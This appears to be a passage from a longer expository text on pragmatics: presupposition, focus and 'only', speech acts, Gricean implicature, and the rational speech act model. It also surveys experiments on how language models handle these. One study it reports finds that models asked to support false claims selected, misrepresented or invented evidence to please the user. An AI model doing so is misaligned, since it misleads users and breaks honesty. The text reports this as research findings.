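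Philosophers have argued for more than a century about sentences whose presuppositions are false. Bertrand Russell held that "The king of France is bald" is false, because part of what it claims is that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950, as Frege had suggested earlier, that it is neither true nor false. In 1964 Strawson noticed that people's judgements depend on what the sentence is about. "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France" seems simply false, but people hesitate a little more over "The king of France visited the exhibition yesterday." If the sentence is about the exhibition, one can go through the visitors and find no king among them, but if it is about the king, there is no such person whose visits one could check.

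Robert Stalnaker shifted attention from sentences to the people who use them. On his view, speakers presuppose something by treating it as part of the common ground, even if it was not already there. A speaker who mentions meeting Fred's sister can expect a hearer who didn't know Fred had a sister to accept that he has one and carry on. Linguists call this acceptance *accommodation*.

Accommodation saves time, but it also lets a speaker slip in a claim that the hearer hasn't accepted. Suppose a journalist asks, "When did the company stop hiding its losses?" A spokesman who answers "Last year" admits that the company hid them, and one who answers "It hasn't" admits that it still does. Kobozeva points out that a plain "No, that's not true" doesn't deny a presupposition, which makes presuppositions useful to people who want to manipulate others. The spokesman has to interrupt the exchange and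 object to the assumption itself. In English, people often do this with "Hey, wait a minute."

### The question under discussion

Roberts (2012), *Information structure in discourse*, describes conversation as a cooperative game whose aim is to find out how things are. The players ask questions and make assertions. A question puts forward a set of propositions, and an assertion helps settle which of them are true. If the only people are Mary, Alice and Grace, "Who did Mary invite?" puts forward two propositions, that Mary invited Alice and that Mary invited Grace. A complete answer settles both, so there are 2² = 4 complete answers: Alice alone, Grace alone, both, or neither. "Mary didn't invite Grace" is a partial answer because it rules out only two of the four.

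People often ask one question in order to answer another. In Roberts's example, Hilary and Robin may each have eaten bagels or tofu. To find out who ate what, the speakers ask what Hilary ate, and to find that out, they ask whether she ate bagels. Roberts models the open questions as a stack, with the *question under discussion* on top. Speakers add each new question to the top and remove it when they have answered it. Once they know whether Hilary ate bagels and whether she ate tofu, they have also answered what she ate, so they remove that question too and can turn to Robin.

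Most of the questions that sentences answer go unasked, but in English, listeners can often work them out from stress. "JOHN painted the shed yesterday" answers "Who painted the shed?", while "John painted the shed YESTERDAY" answers "When did John paint the shed?" Rooth's *Notions of Focus Anaphoricity* traces the modern term *focus* to Michael Halliday, who applied it in 1967 to the stressed part of sentences like these.

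The linguist Mats Rooth turned this observation into a theory called *alternative semantics*, which gives each sentence two values. The ordinary value of a sentence *S*, written ⟦*S*⟧, is the proposition it expresses. Its focus value, written ‖*S*‖, is the set of propositions one gets by replacing the stressed part with other things of the same kind:

- ‖Mary invited ALICE‖ = {Mary invited *x*, for each person *x*}
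- ‖MARY invited Alice‖ = {*x* invited Alice, for each person *x*}

For Roberts, an assertion fits a question if its focus alternatives are the same as the possible answers to the question. So "Mary invited ALICE" fits "Who did Mary invite?", but "MARY invited Alice" would be a strange reply.

The same idea helps to explain presuppositions. Somebody who says "It was Kristie who solved the problem" seems to be answering the question "Who solved the problem?", and people who ask that usually accept that somebody did. *Questions Under Discussion* (Beaver, Roberts and colleagues, 2017) uses such links to analyze presupposition and packaging together.

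### The book, the pen and the word "only"

In the examples about the shed and the invitations, stress affects which question a sentence answers but not whether it is true. In a sentence with "only", stress can affect truth as well. Suppose that Anna gave Ben a book and a pen and gave nobody else anything. On Rooth's approach, "only" roughly takes *S* for granted and adds that the other alternatives are false. More exactly, *only S* is true if every true proposition in ‖*S*‖ follows from ⟦*S*⟧.

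| Sentence | Alternatives | True alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna only gave the BOOK to Ben | She gave Ben the book; she gave Ben the pen | Both | False |
| Anna only gave the book to BEN | She gave the book to Ben; to Clara; to Dmitri | The gift to Ben | True |

The words and their order stay the same, but moving the stress changes whether the sentence is true. With the stress on "book", the alternatives are the things Anna might have given Ben. She also gave him the pen, which doesn't follow from her giving him the book, so the sentence is false. With the stress on "Ben", the alternatives are the people who might have received the book. Nobody else did, so the sentence is true.

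"Usually" behaves in much the same way. If Sarah rarely runs, but goes in the morning when she does, then "Sarah usually runs in the MORNING" is true and "Sarah usually RUNS in the morning" is false. Linguists disagree about how stress produces these effects. In 1985 Rooth built the sensitivity to focus into the meanings of the words themselves. Roberts derives it from the conversation. Stress on "book" shows that the question is what Anna gave Ben, and "only" rules out the other answers to that question. *No alternative to alternatives* takes up a separate dispute about whether the theory needs a set of alternatives. For "usually", some linguists argue that a presupposition, here that Sarah runs at some time, can explain the effect instead.

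On any of these accounts, packaging can change the truth conditions of a sentence. Kobozeva allows that packaging and proposition are inseparable in one case, because what the hearer already knows affects whether a speaker refers to something definitely or indefinitely ("the passport" or "a passport"). "Only" is a second, more troublesome case. LEIBNIZ was supposed to record the proposition and ignore the other aspects, but it could not identify the proposition in "Anna only gave the book to Ben" without first working out the packaging. Ostapov's engineer and expert might stress the sentence differently, and each conclude that the other had got the facts wrong.

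In writing, readers have to infer the stress from context. If the previous line was "What did Anna give Ben?", they will hear it on "book". If they have just read that Clara also wanted the book, they will hear it on "Ben". A writer can help by moving "only", since "gave only the book to Ben" is much less ambiguous.

### Do language models pick up the main point?

Language models learn mostly from written text, which leaves out most of this stress but includes word order, commas, capitals and italics. It also includes many examples of how people reply to one another. In *Hey, wait a minute*, Kim and Misra (2025) used replies to test whether models distinguish the main point of a sentence from an aside. In "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous!" the main point is that the librarian is famous, so a reply about pasta would be slightly odd.

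To avoid writing the replies themselves, Kim and Misra used each model to generate them. They split the sentence into "The librarian likes pasta" and "The librarian is famous" and kept the model's ten most probable replies to each. Then they calculated how probable each reply was after the original sentence, averaged over the tokens in the reply. They compared every reply about fame with every reply about pasta, which gave 100 comparisons for each of 300 sentences.

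A model might favour the librarian's fame simply because it comes last. The researchers therefore ran the same comparison on "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", in which neither part is an aside. The ten models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, favoured the later part more strongly when the earlier part was an aside. Swapping the two facts made no significant difference. Instruction-trained models showed a stronger preference than base models, while size had no notable effect.

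In a second experiment, the replies began with either "No, that's not true!" or "Hey, wait a minute". The models' preference for the main point was weaker after "Hey, wait a minute", as expected, since people use that phrase to respond to something in the background. But the preference didn't reverse, although it can in people. The models were small, and the test used only one English construction, which marks off the background with a pair of commas, while presuppositions are seldom marked that way.

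Cuneo, Graves and colleagues (2025), in *For GPT-4 as with Humans*, tested a less obvious effect of packaging. English speakers find "Who did the custodian unlock the door by admitting?" clumsy and "Who did the custodian unlock the door while admitting?" worse. One explanation is that a question puts the person it asks about in the foreground, but "while admitting" puts the same person in the background. A graded version of the negation test measures how far in the background something is. People who are told that a woman didn't learn about the Civil War *while* reading the news tend to think she did read the news, but people who are told that she didn't learn about it *by* reading the news tend to think she didn't read it.

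The researchers gave both tasks to GPT-4, OpenAI's largest available model in January 2025, using 144 sets of sentences from an earlier study of people. In one task, GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 how far the relevant content still held when the sentence was negated. In the other, it rated the acceptability of questions and similar constructions from 1 to 7. The more strongly GPT-4 had rated something as background, the less acceptable it rated a question about it. Its ratings of plain statements depended on this much less. People show the same pattern, and GPT-4 showed it again on newly written sentences, which it could not have memorised.

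Cuneo and colleagues then gave GPT-4 one of two sentences before a question like "Then who did Marcus write a letter?" It received either "Marcus didn't write her a letter" or the same sentence with "HER" in capitals for emphasis. Among the 72 questions rated below 6 after the plain sentence, the capitals raised the average rating by 0.44 points. This is good evidence that context affects the ratings, but the size of the effect is doubtful because low-rated questions have more room to go up than down, and the researchers also told GPT-4 to focus on the part in capitals. The study also used only GPT-4's stated ratings, which may not reflect what the model does when it writes.

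*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Anna's gifts. Pasternak made 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is stressed, covering "only", "too", words like "usually", answers to questions, and contrast. In one pair, the context is that Larry's Pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else, so the right continuation is "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR", not "only serves DRINKS at the bar". He marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, and tested 17 models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

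Pasternak scored the models in two main ways. He first compared the probabilities of the two sentences given the background, and all 17 models did better than chance. He also asked the models to choose the better sentence. Small models did badly at this, but Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, achieved the study's best score, 95.3%. Pasternak suspected that comparing probabilities underestimated the larger models, because they rarely put words in capitals or bold unless asked to, which makes both sentences improbable. He then replaced the usual markers with random strings, as in "$:#book#:$". Accuracy fell under both methods and, as he had predicted, fell further when he compared probabilities. All the models still beat chance on that method, so they had learned something more general than how italics are used.

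Larger models also did slightly better than chance when Pasternak removed the background, which means that some pairs contained clues to the answer. These clues explain only a little of the models' success, because scores were much higher with the background. A more important limit is that the test gave the models the facts and had them find the matching stress. A reader usually has to go the other way, from "Anna only gave the BOOK to Ben" to the conclusion that Ben got no pen. A model that can match stress to facts has much of what it needs for this, but Pasternak didn't test whether it would draw the conclusion.

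### Assumptions about wetsuits and vaccines

Presuppositions are harder to assess in sentences with "if". "If Theo is a scuba diver, then he will bring his wet suit" suggests that Theo has a wetsuit if he dives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the condition is instead that Theo is in a generous mood, the sentence suggests that he has a wetsuit whatever his mood, because being generous doesn't affect whether he has one. Theorists still disagree about how hearers reach the stronger conclusion.

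Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, asked 120 people and four models to rate from 0 to 7 how likely such presuppositions were to be true for 90 sentences. People gave lower ratings when the "if" part had nothing to do with the possession, especially for unlikely possessions. The small model Qwen2.5-7B matched people's ratings best, with a correlation of at most 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match. OpenAI's GPT-5 showed no significant correlation. It gave a 6 to Jack having a wetsuit when the sentence was about him being a diver, and the same rating to Sara having one when the sentence was about her liking coffee.

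Azin and colleagues see this as a failure to notice that diving is relevant to wetsuits and coffee isn't. But the encyclopedia's reasoning about Theo implies that Sara's wetsuit should be the more certain of the two, since the speaker mentions it without making it depend on anything. GPT-5's average ratings without added context fit this, at 5.83 when the "if" part was relevant and 6.53 when it was irrelevant. The people may have been judging how many coffee drinkers own wetsuits, which is sensible but isn't what the speaker took for granted. A poor match with human ratings is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 misunderstood the sentences.

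False presuppositions matter more in practice, because users often build their mistakes into their questions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, some of them false. They turned each claim into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim, with citations. They sent the requests to models that write out intermediate steps before answering, including GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to the same models with this reasoning turned off or reduced.

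Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. Even so, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims across the five kinds of request, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article. Another language model marked the answers, and it agreed well with human markers on a sample of about 400. The study covers models available in December 2025. Stronger ones have since replaced them, so the percentages are probably out of date.

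A model that rejects a claim when asked neutrally, but supports it when someone demands an article, may still have noticed the presupposition. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 failures by two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. In 57% of them, the model expressed some doubt in its written reasoning. In 43% the model selected or misrepresented evidence to support the claim, and in about 12% it invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article. The researchers suggest that the models assume the user wants agreement. A human copywriter might also write the article, knowing that the claim was false, if she thought the client was paying for that.

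## How does a reader work out what a speaker is doing?

The copywriter has to guess what her client is doing when he asks for the article. He may be ordering advertising copy, or he may believe the claim and want to read more about it. His words fit either purpose, so she could get every fact right and still miss the pragmatic aspect of what he said.

### Three acts in one utterance

The philosopher J. L. Austin drew the main distinctions in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). He began with sentences like "I promise to improve". Somebody who says this is making a promise rather than describing one, so it would be strange to answer "That's true." Austin first distinguished these *performative* sentences from ordinary statements. He then noticed that saying "I state that the shop is closed" is also an action, and concluded that speaking always involves doing something.

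J. L. Austin divided what a speaker does into three acts. The *locutionary* act is saying certain words with a certain meaning. The *illocutionary* act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as warning, asking or promising. The *perlocutionary* act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as frightening or persuading someone.

Kobozeva's example is the Russian *Poprobuy tol'ko!*, roughly "Just try!" It urges the hearer to taste something when said over a plate of food, but it is a threat when said to somebody about to misbehave. The threat may frighten the hearer, make him laugh, or provoke him into going ahead. It is a threat in all three cases, so a hearer who laughs may have fully understood it.

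Kobozeva leaves the effect on the hearer out of a sentence's content, because the same sentence can have different effects and different sentences can have the same effect. A passenger who wants a seat can say "I ask you to move over", "Move over, please" or "Won't you move over?" Each makes the purpose plain, but whether the other person moves depends on his manners and how much room there is. Kobozeva makes an exception for reports, because reporting something normally gives the hearer the information at once. That seems right only if a hearer can have information without believing it.

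The grammatical form of a sentence is a poor guide to what the speaker is doing in saying it (the illocutionary act). An imperative can permit an action without urging it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which might be a prediction, a command or a threat.

### What makes an utterance a request

John Searle tried to specify what each kind of speech act requires. In *Speech Acts* (1969) he listed the conditions for making a request, and in a 1975 paper he observed that people often make requests indirectly by mentioning one of these conditions. The table shows the conditions alongside some ways of asking for salt.

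| Condition | What a request requires | Indirect version |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional content | The speaker refers to a future act by the hearer | "Will you pass the salt?" |
| Preparatory | The hearer can do it, and it isn't obvious that he would do it anyway | "Can you pass the salt?" |
| Sincerity | The speaker wants him to do it | "I'd like you to pass the salt." |
| Essential | The utterance counts as an attempt to get him to do it | |

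The conditions fail in different ways. Asking a man to pass salt he can't reach is a faulty request, and he will probably say so. Asking for salt one doesn't want is an insincere request, but still a request, and the hearer may never know. The pattern also explains why speakers can state the sincerity condition but not ask about it, since "Do I want you to pass the salt?" would only confuse the hearer.

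A hearer can tell from these patterns that a request is possible, but not whether the speaker is making one. "Can you swim?" has the same form as "Can you pass the salt?" but is usually a plain question. Some requests follow no pattern, such as "It's cold in here" from a guest who wants the window closed. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) notes that even people can find such requests ambiguous without enough context. The hearer has to infer what the speaker wants, and Paul Grice offered the most influential account of how hearers do this.

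### Meaning something and implying it

Grice started from what it is for a person to mean something. In "Meaning" (1957) he compared two ways of telling Mr X about his wife and Mr Y. Somebody might show Mr X a photograph of the pair behaving too affectionately. Mr X will draw his own conclusion, whether or not he realises that anyone wanted him to. If the informant instead draws a picture of the scene, Mr X will learn something only if he sees that the informant is trying to tell him something. Grice thought only the drawing was a case of meaning. On his account, a speaker means something by an utterance if he intends

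1. to produce some response in the hearer, such as a belief,
2. the hearer to recognise that intention, and
3. the hearer's recognition of it to be part of the reason for the response.

Searle objected that Grice's account requires the wrong effect. A witness may tell the court that she saw nothing, and mean it, without expecting anyone to believe her. Searle held that a speaker needs the hearer only to understand what she is doing, and that belief is a further, perlocutionary effect. Grice's idea still holds after this correction, because the aim of being understood, unlike most aims, is achieved as soon as the hearer recognises it.

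In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) examined what speakers convey without saying it. A asks B how their friend C is getting on in his new job at a bank. B replies that C is doing quite well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. With the last remark, B says only that C has stayed out of prison, but seems to suggest that C is the sort of person who might steal. Grice called such a suggestion an *implicature*.

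Hearers can work out implicatures, he argued, because conversation is normally a cooperative activity. His *cooperative principle* is that speakers contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He divided the details into four groups of maxims and compared each to ordinary teamwork:

| Maxims | In conversation | Outside conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the purpose needs, and no more | Someone who needs four screws expects four, not two or six |
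| Quality | Don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for | A cook who asks for sugar doesn't expect salt |
| Relation | Be relevant | A cook mixing ingredients doesn't expect a good book |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | A helper should show what he is doing and get on with it |

A speaker can break a maxim quietly, which misleads people, or opt out openly by saying that their lips are sealed. Sometimes two maxims clash, as when a speaker lacks the evidence to be as informative as the hearer would like. A speaker can also *flout* a maxim, breaking it so obviously that the hearer looks for another explanation.

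The pupils who told their teacher that Vasya Ivanov was ill, when she had asked where he was, provide an example. Following Grice's pattern, she could reason like this:

1. They have said that he is ill, which doesn't name a place.
2. I have no reason to think that they have stopped cooperating.
3. They would be cooperating if they thought he was at home because of his illness.
4. They know that I can work this out.
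5. They have done nothing to stop me from thinking it.
6. So they mean that he is at home.

The pattern shows what would justify the teacher's conclusion, though nobody supposes that she goes through it consciously. It also shows why she may be wrong, since one of the pupils could add "but he came in anyway". Speakers can *cancel* an implicature, but not an entailment, without contradicting themselves. "Some of the students passed" usually suggests that not all of them did, but the speaker can add "In fact, they all did." Adding "In fact, none of them did" would take back the original statement.

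Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson replaced the maxims with a single principle in *Relevance* (1986). On their theory, an utterance is more relevant to a hearer the more it usefully changes what he believes, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. A speaker demands attention, and so implies that the utterance is worth the effort. The hearer therefore tries interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first that is relevant enough. When the teacher hears "He's ill", she thinks at once of a boy at home in bed. This tells her what she wanted to know, so she stops there, without having to notice that anyone broke a maxim.

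Relevance theory has the advantage of covering what a speaker says as well as what he implies. Grice pointed out that a hearer of "He is in the grip of a vice" has to decide whether the man has a bad habit or has caught part of himself in a tool, but he applied his maxims mainly to what speakers imply. The theory's weakness is that effort and effect are hard to measure, so it can explain almost any interpretation once we know which one the hearer chose.

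Timing experiments offer one of the few tests. If implicatures take effort, people should need extra time to get from "some" to "not all". Adults who reject "Some elephants are mammals", presumably because all elephants are, respond more slowly than those who accept it, and adults reject it less often under time pressure. But *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that others dispute these findings. Stephen Levinson's rival theory is that people assume "not all" by default and give it up only when something counts against it.

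### Working backwards from a plan

Computer scientists turned these ideas into programs by treating speech as part of planning. A planning program has a list of operators, each with conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. To get a robot into the next room, for example, the program may need an operator for opening the door. Cohen and Perrault, in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (1979), added operators for speech, with effects on people's beliefs and goals.

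Suppose Anna wants Boris to open the door. In Cohen and Perrault's scheme, she can use the operator REQUEST if she believes that he can open it and that he knows he can. REQUEST makes Boris believe that Anna wants the door open, but a separate operator, CAUSE-TO-WANT, has to apply before he wants to open it. These two operators encode Kobozeva's distinction between a request and its success. Kobozeva made an exception for reports, but Cohen and Perrault did not. Their INFORM operator only makes the hearer believe that the speaker believes something, and a further operator, CONVINCE, has to apply before the hearer believes it too, so their version handles liars and sceptics better.

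To understand an utterance, a program can run this process in reverse, from the act to the plan behind it. In *Analyzing Intention in Utterances* (1980), James Allen and Perrault imagined a clerk at a railway information desk. A traveller says "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" and the clerk answers "Gate 10." The traveller has named no question, so the program has to find one:

1. People come to this desk because they want to board a train or to meet one.
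2. The train is going to Windsor, so he probably wants to board it.
3. To board it, he has to be at the right place at the right time.
4. He mentioned the time, so he knows that already.
5. He may not know the gate, and this could make his plan fail.
6. So the helpful thing is to tell him the gate.

The same method handles indirect requests. Someone who asks "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" would gain nothing from learning only that the clerk knows. But the clerk must know the departure time to give it, so the question makes sense as a step towards finding it out. *A plan-based analysis of indirect speech acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) is based on the hypothesis that people can recognise what others are doing, infer their goals and cooperate in achieving them.

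The clerk's program works because people at the desk have only two likely goals. Outside the station, people have thousands, and a programmer would have to supply the conditions and effects for each. Plan recognition thus had the same difficulty as Schank's scripts, but its explanation of why the clerk should mention the gate is still hard to improve on.

### From "some" to "not all" in three equations

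A later approach replaces chains of deduction with probabilities. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced it in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), and it is now known as the *rational speech act* model. It describes a listener who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler listener:

- *L₀(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) · P(w)*
- *S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(α[log L₀(w | u) − C(u)])*
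- *L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)*

Here *w* is a way things might be and *u* is an utterance. *P(w)* is how probable *w* seemed beforehand, and ⟦*u*⟧*(w)* is 1 if *u* is true in *w* and 0 otherwise. The sign ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1. The literal listener *L₀* rules out every *w* in which *u* is false. The speaker *S₁* prefers utterances that would lead *L₀* to the truth. *C(u)* is a penalty on an utterance, for example for its length, and *α* measures how consistently the speaker picks the best utterance. The pragmatic listener *L₁* estimates how likely such a speaker would be to say *u* in each *w*.

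Suppose a teacher says "Some of the students passed". Her listener knows that at least one passed, and thinks it equally likely that all did or only some did. She could also have said "All of the students passed". Let *α* be 1 and the cost of each sentence be 0.

| | Not all passed | All passed |
|---|---|---|
| *L₀*'s belief after "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *L₀*'s belief after "all" | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that *S₁* says "some" | 1 | 1/3 |
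| *L₁*'s belief after "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The literal listener learns nothing from "some", since it is true either way. If not all passed, the speaker can't truthfully say "all", so she says "some". If all passed, "some" leaves *L₀* half sure of the truth and "all" leaves him certain. She chooses in proportion to these values, so she says "some" with probability (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. The pragmatic listener combines these chances with his equal priors, and his belief that not all passed becomes

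(1 × 1/2) ÷ (1 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 3/4.

The listener has raised his belief in "not all" from 1/2 to 3/4 using only the literal meanings and the assumption that the speaker is trying to be informative. With a more consistent speaker, *α* = 2, it rises to 5/6. Grice's pattern does not represent such degrees of belief. If the listener had been 90% sure beforehand that everyone passed, hearing "some" would raise his belief in "not all" only from 10% to 19%, which is sensible because a strong expectation should survive a slightly odd choice of words.

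The result also depends on which alternatives the modeller lets the speaker consider. If she could say "Some but not all of the students passed" with no penalty for length, she would choose plain "some" one time in three in either situation. The listener's belief would then stay at 1/2 and the implicature would vanish. Penalizing the longer sentence for its length restores the implicature, but the modeller still has to decide which sentences to include.

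*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning* (2026) addresses this by using language models to generate the alternatives. One of its models interprets a remark by explaining the speaker's behaviour through Grice's maxims. Overall, it fitted people's choices better than models without those assumptions, though with some language models it did no better. The component that checked whether the maxims were broken classified nearly all of them as broken, while people were less likely to do so.

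### Telling the heating about grandma

All these accounts require a hearer to represent what the speaker wants. Klimczak, Wirsching and beim Graben (2020) designed a heating controller that does without this. The controller can transcribe speech but has no stored knowledge of words, families or journeys. When a woman tells it "I go to grandma now", it has to learn that this means "don't heat". A human hearer could infer that she will be out and that an empty flat needs no heating, but Klimczak and colleagues thought such reasoning was beyond the technology of the time.

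Their solution was to define meaning by what the machine can do. The heating is either on or off, and the meaning of an utterance is a rule that takes the controller from one state to another. The controller learns these rules by trial and error. If the user is silent, it assumes she is content and does nothing. If she says something it has no rule for in its present state, it treats this as a complaint, switches the heating on or off, and stores that change as a rule. If she then complains again, it corrects the rule.

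| Heating before | What she says | Heating after | Stored rule for the grandma sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | "I go to grandma now" | Off | on → off |
| Off, on another day | "I go to grandma now" | On | on → off; off → on |
| On | "No!" | Off | on → off; off → off |

After the correction, the controller turns the heating off, or leaves it off, when she mentions her grandmother. It now responds as she wants, which is part of understanding an utterance correctly for a shared purpose.

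But the controller has no information about why she wants this, so it generalises badly. It treats "I'm off to see my grandmother" as a new sentence, and if the heating is off, it will turn it on. If she had said "Thank you" straight after the first change, the controller would have treated this as a complaint, switched the heating back on, and revised the grandma sentence to mean "keep heating". It also cannot detect that she was talking to her husband.

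### How well do language models recover what speakers mean?

In *Large language models are not zero-shot communicators* (2022), Laura Ruis and colleagues tested whether language models can work out what a reply implies. They gave models exchanges such as "Did you leave fingerprints?" "I wore gloves", and asked whether the reply meant yes or no. Most models did little better than guessing. Models trained to follow instructions did much better, and in a later version of the study GPT-4, when prompted to reason step by step, roughly matched the average person.

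Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues made a more recent comparison in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026). They collected 271 implicatures from several sources and asked 90 people how likely each implied statement was. They asked models, the newest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to judge whether the same statements were true or false.

| Source of the implicature | People | Best model |
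|---|---|---|
| "Some" in telephone conversations | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Newspaper articles | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Invented two-line exchanges | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Other remarks in telephone conversations | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The perfect score for "some" shows very little. Llama 3.3 70B and another model also got every item right without seeing what the speaker had said, because a statement like "not all places tax them" is plausible anyway. The gap in real conversations is better evidence of a weakness, although it is based on 50 items. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the models, because the human figure combines ratings from about five people per item, which smooths out individual mistakes.

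Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested cancellation, in which a speaker's later words weaken something they implied earlier. In one example, Bo asks whether he can help, and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. This suggests that Bo could buy them, until Aya adds that Cai must have got around to it by now. To answer correctly, a person or model had to recognise the suggestion and then believe it less. On the real conversations, people did both 72% of the time. The best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning turned on, scored 40%, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 32%.

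GPT-5.4 also scored 32% when the second remark strengthened the suggestion, but that figure is probably too low. The researchers estimated the model's confidence by sampling ten answers, so if all ten were already "true" before the second remark, the estimate could not rise.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help. Kou and colleagues varied how long 40 open models and seven closed ones reasoned before answering. In 30 of the open models, longer reasoning made the model significantly less likely to read "some" as "not all", or "or" as "not both". GPT-5 showed the same change, by 21 percentage points for "some" and 19 for "or". When the researchers interrupted Qwen3-8B partway through, it tended to reach the everyday reading early and drop it as it reasoned further. It favoured "not all" in 36% of cases at the start, 52% after 128 tokens, and 1% at the end.

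This seems to fit Levinson's theory, in which people assume "not all" and may then cancel it, better than the view that implicatures need extra effort. But it is weak evidence about people, because generating more tokens may be nothing like human effort. It also isn't clear evidence of misunderstanding, because "some" literally allows "all" and it is reasonable for a model trained heavily on mathematics to take that into account. The same models often improved at indirect answers like the one about gloves. The pattern wasn't universal, since DeepSeek-V4 moved towards "not all" and Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved in opposite directions depending on the answer format.

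The form of the question can matter even more than the model. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested small, older models on 60 pairs of words such as "some" and "all" or "warm" and "hot". The Qwen2 models scored very low when she compared the probabilities of two interpretations, but often close to perfect when she asked them to choose between the same two. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) reports an even larger difference. Saying that Larry "caused the car to stop", instead of "stopped the car", suggests that he did it in some unusual way, perhaps with the handbrake. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite got none of 188 such items right when asked directly and all of them when the prompt introduced the principle behind the inference. The model could apply the principle but didn't do so unprompted, as listeners constantly have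 to.

### Holidays, grandmothers and the Ganges

Most of these tests are in English. *VakyArth* (Singh, Balaji Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one, a mother walks into her son's room at eleven in the morning and asks in Hindi whether today is a holiday. She is telling him to get up. In another, a Punjabi speaker says he will bathe in the Ganges once his daughter is married, which expresses relief at having done his duty. All five models interpreted this as a plan to travel.

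The table shows how often each model chose the right interpretation of a speech act from four options.

| Model | Hindi | Punjabi | Tamil | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 33% | 44% | 56% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 78% | 33% | 78% |
| Sarvam-105B | 100% | 67% | 44% | 78% |
| Command-A-111B | 100% | 78% | 44% | 89% |

Each percentage seems to rest on only nine or ten questions, so small differences mean nothing. The errors across the whole test are more informative. When one of the wrong options was clearly the literal reading, the models chose it in 59% of their mistakes, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They did worse when they had no list of interpretations to choose from, as in everyday use, and had to judge whether a statement followed from the utterance.

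Avoiding these failures depends as much on knowing customs as on reasoning about intentions. A visitor from Norway might also expect the father to travel to the Ganges. Gemma-4-31B's results suggest that a model can learn many of these customs without special training in Indian languages. The test includes no closed models, so it doesn't show what the strongest systems could do.

### Indirect requests in practice

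People increasingly expect chatbots to understand indirect requests. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 English prompts that users sent to ChatGPT in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were more indirect, more fragmentary and less polite. A user who types "too long" under a draft relies on the program to infer a request for a shorter one.

Misunderstandings do more harm when an agent acts on the user's behalf. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested three models on email tasks in two systems, with the requests rephrased in various styles. Indirect phrasing lowered performance in all six combinations of model and system, significantly in five, and no other style lowered it so consistently. The model that did best on ordinary requests, gpt-5.6-terra, was not the one least affected by changes of wording. Part of the drop with indirect phrasing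 may come from how the requests were rewritten, since the indirect versions often omitted the original verb and may have left out something the agent needed.

A model can also recognise a suitable reply without producing one. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) gave 14 models matching tasks as judges and as speakers. One task concerned the choice between "the sun" and "a sun", which sounds odd because there is only one sun. Qwen-3-14B was 56 percentage points more accurate when it judged such sentences than when it had to fill in the right word. The stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always filled in the right word but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges. The study didn't test implicature, so the contrast may not hold there.

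The newest models tested in these experiments are GPT-5.4 and gpt-5.6-terra, and stronger ones have since appeared. Models from the first half of 2026 still had trouble with real conversations and indirect requests, but we can't tell from the results how much of that trouble remains.

### Does a hearer need intentions of its own?

Some of these accounts suggest that only something with purposes of its own can recognise the purposes of others. Grice thought conversation was a joint activity in which each party, even in a chat over the garden wall, has to identify for a while with what the other wants from it. A system that wants nothing can't do that. The planning programs also suggest this, since they interpret other people's plans with the operators they use to make their own. On this view, the clerk can tell what the traveller wants because he has had to catch trains himself.

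The opposite answer is that a hearer needs only a good model of somebody else's purposes. The pragmatic listener in the rational speech act model is an equation. It has no purposes of its own, but it includes a term for a speaker who wants to be informative, and it gets from "some" to "not all" by calculating what such a speaker would say. Frank and Goodman supplied the speaker's purpose themselves, but an objection on that ground concerns where the model came from, not what it needs in order to work. People also recognise many aims they have never shared, as when a detective works out a murderer's motive.

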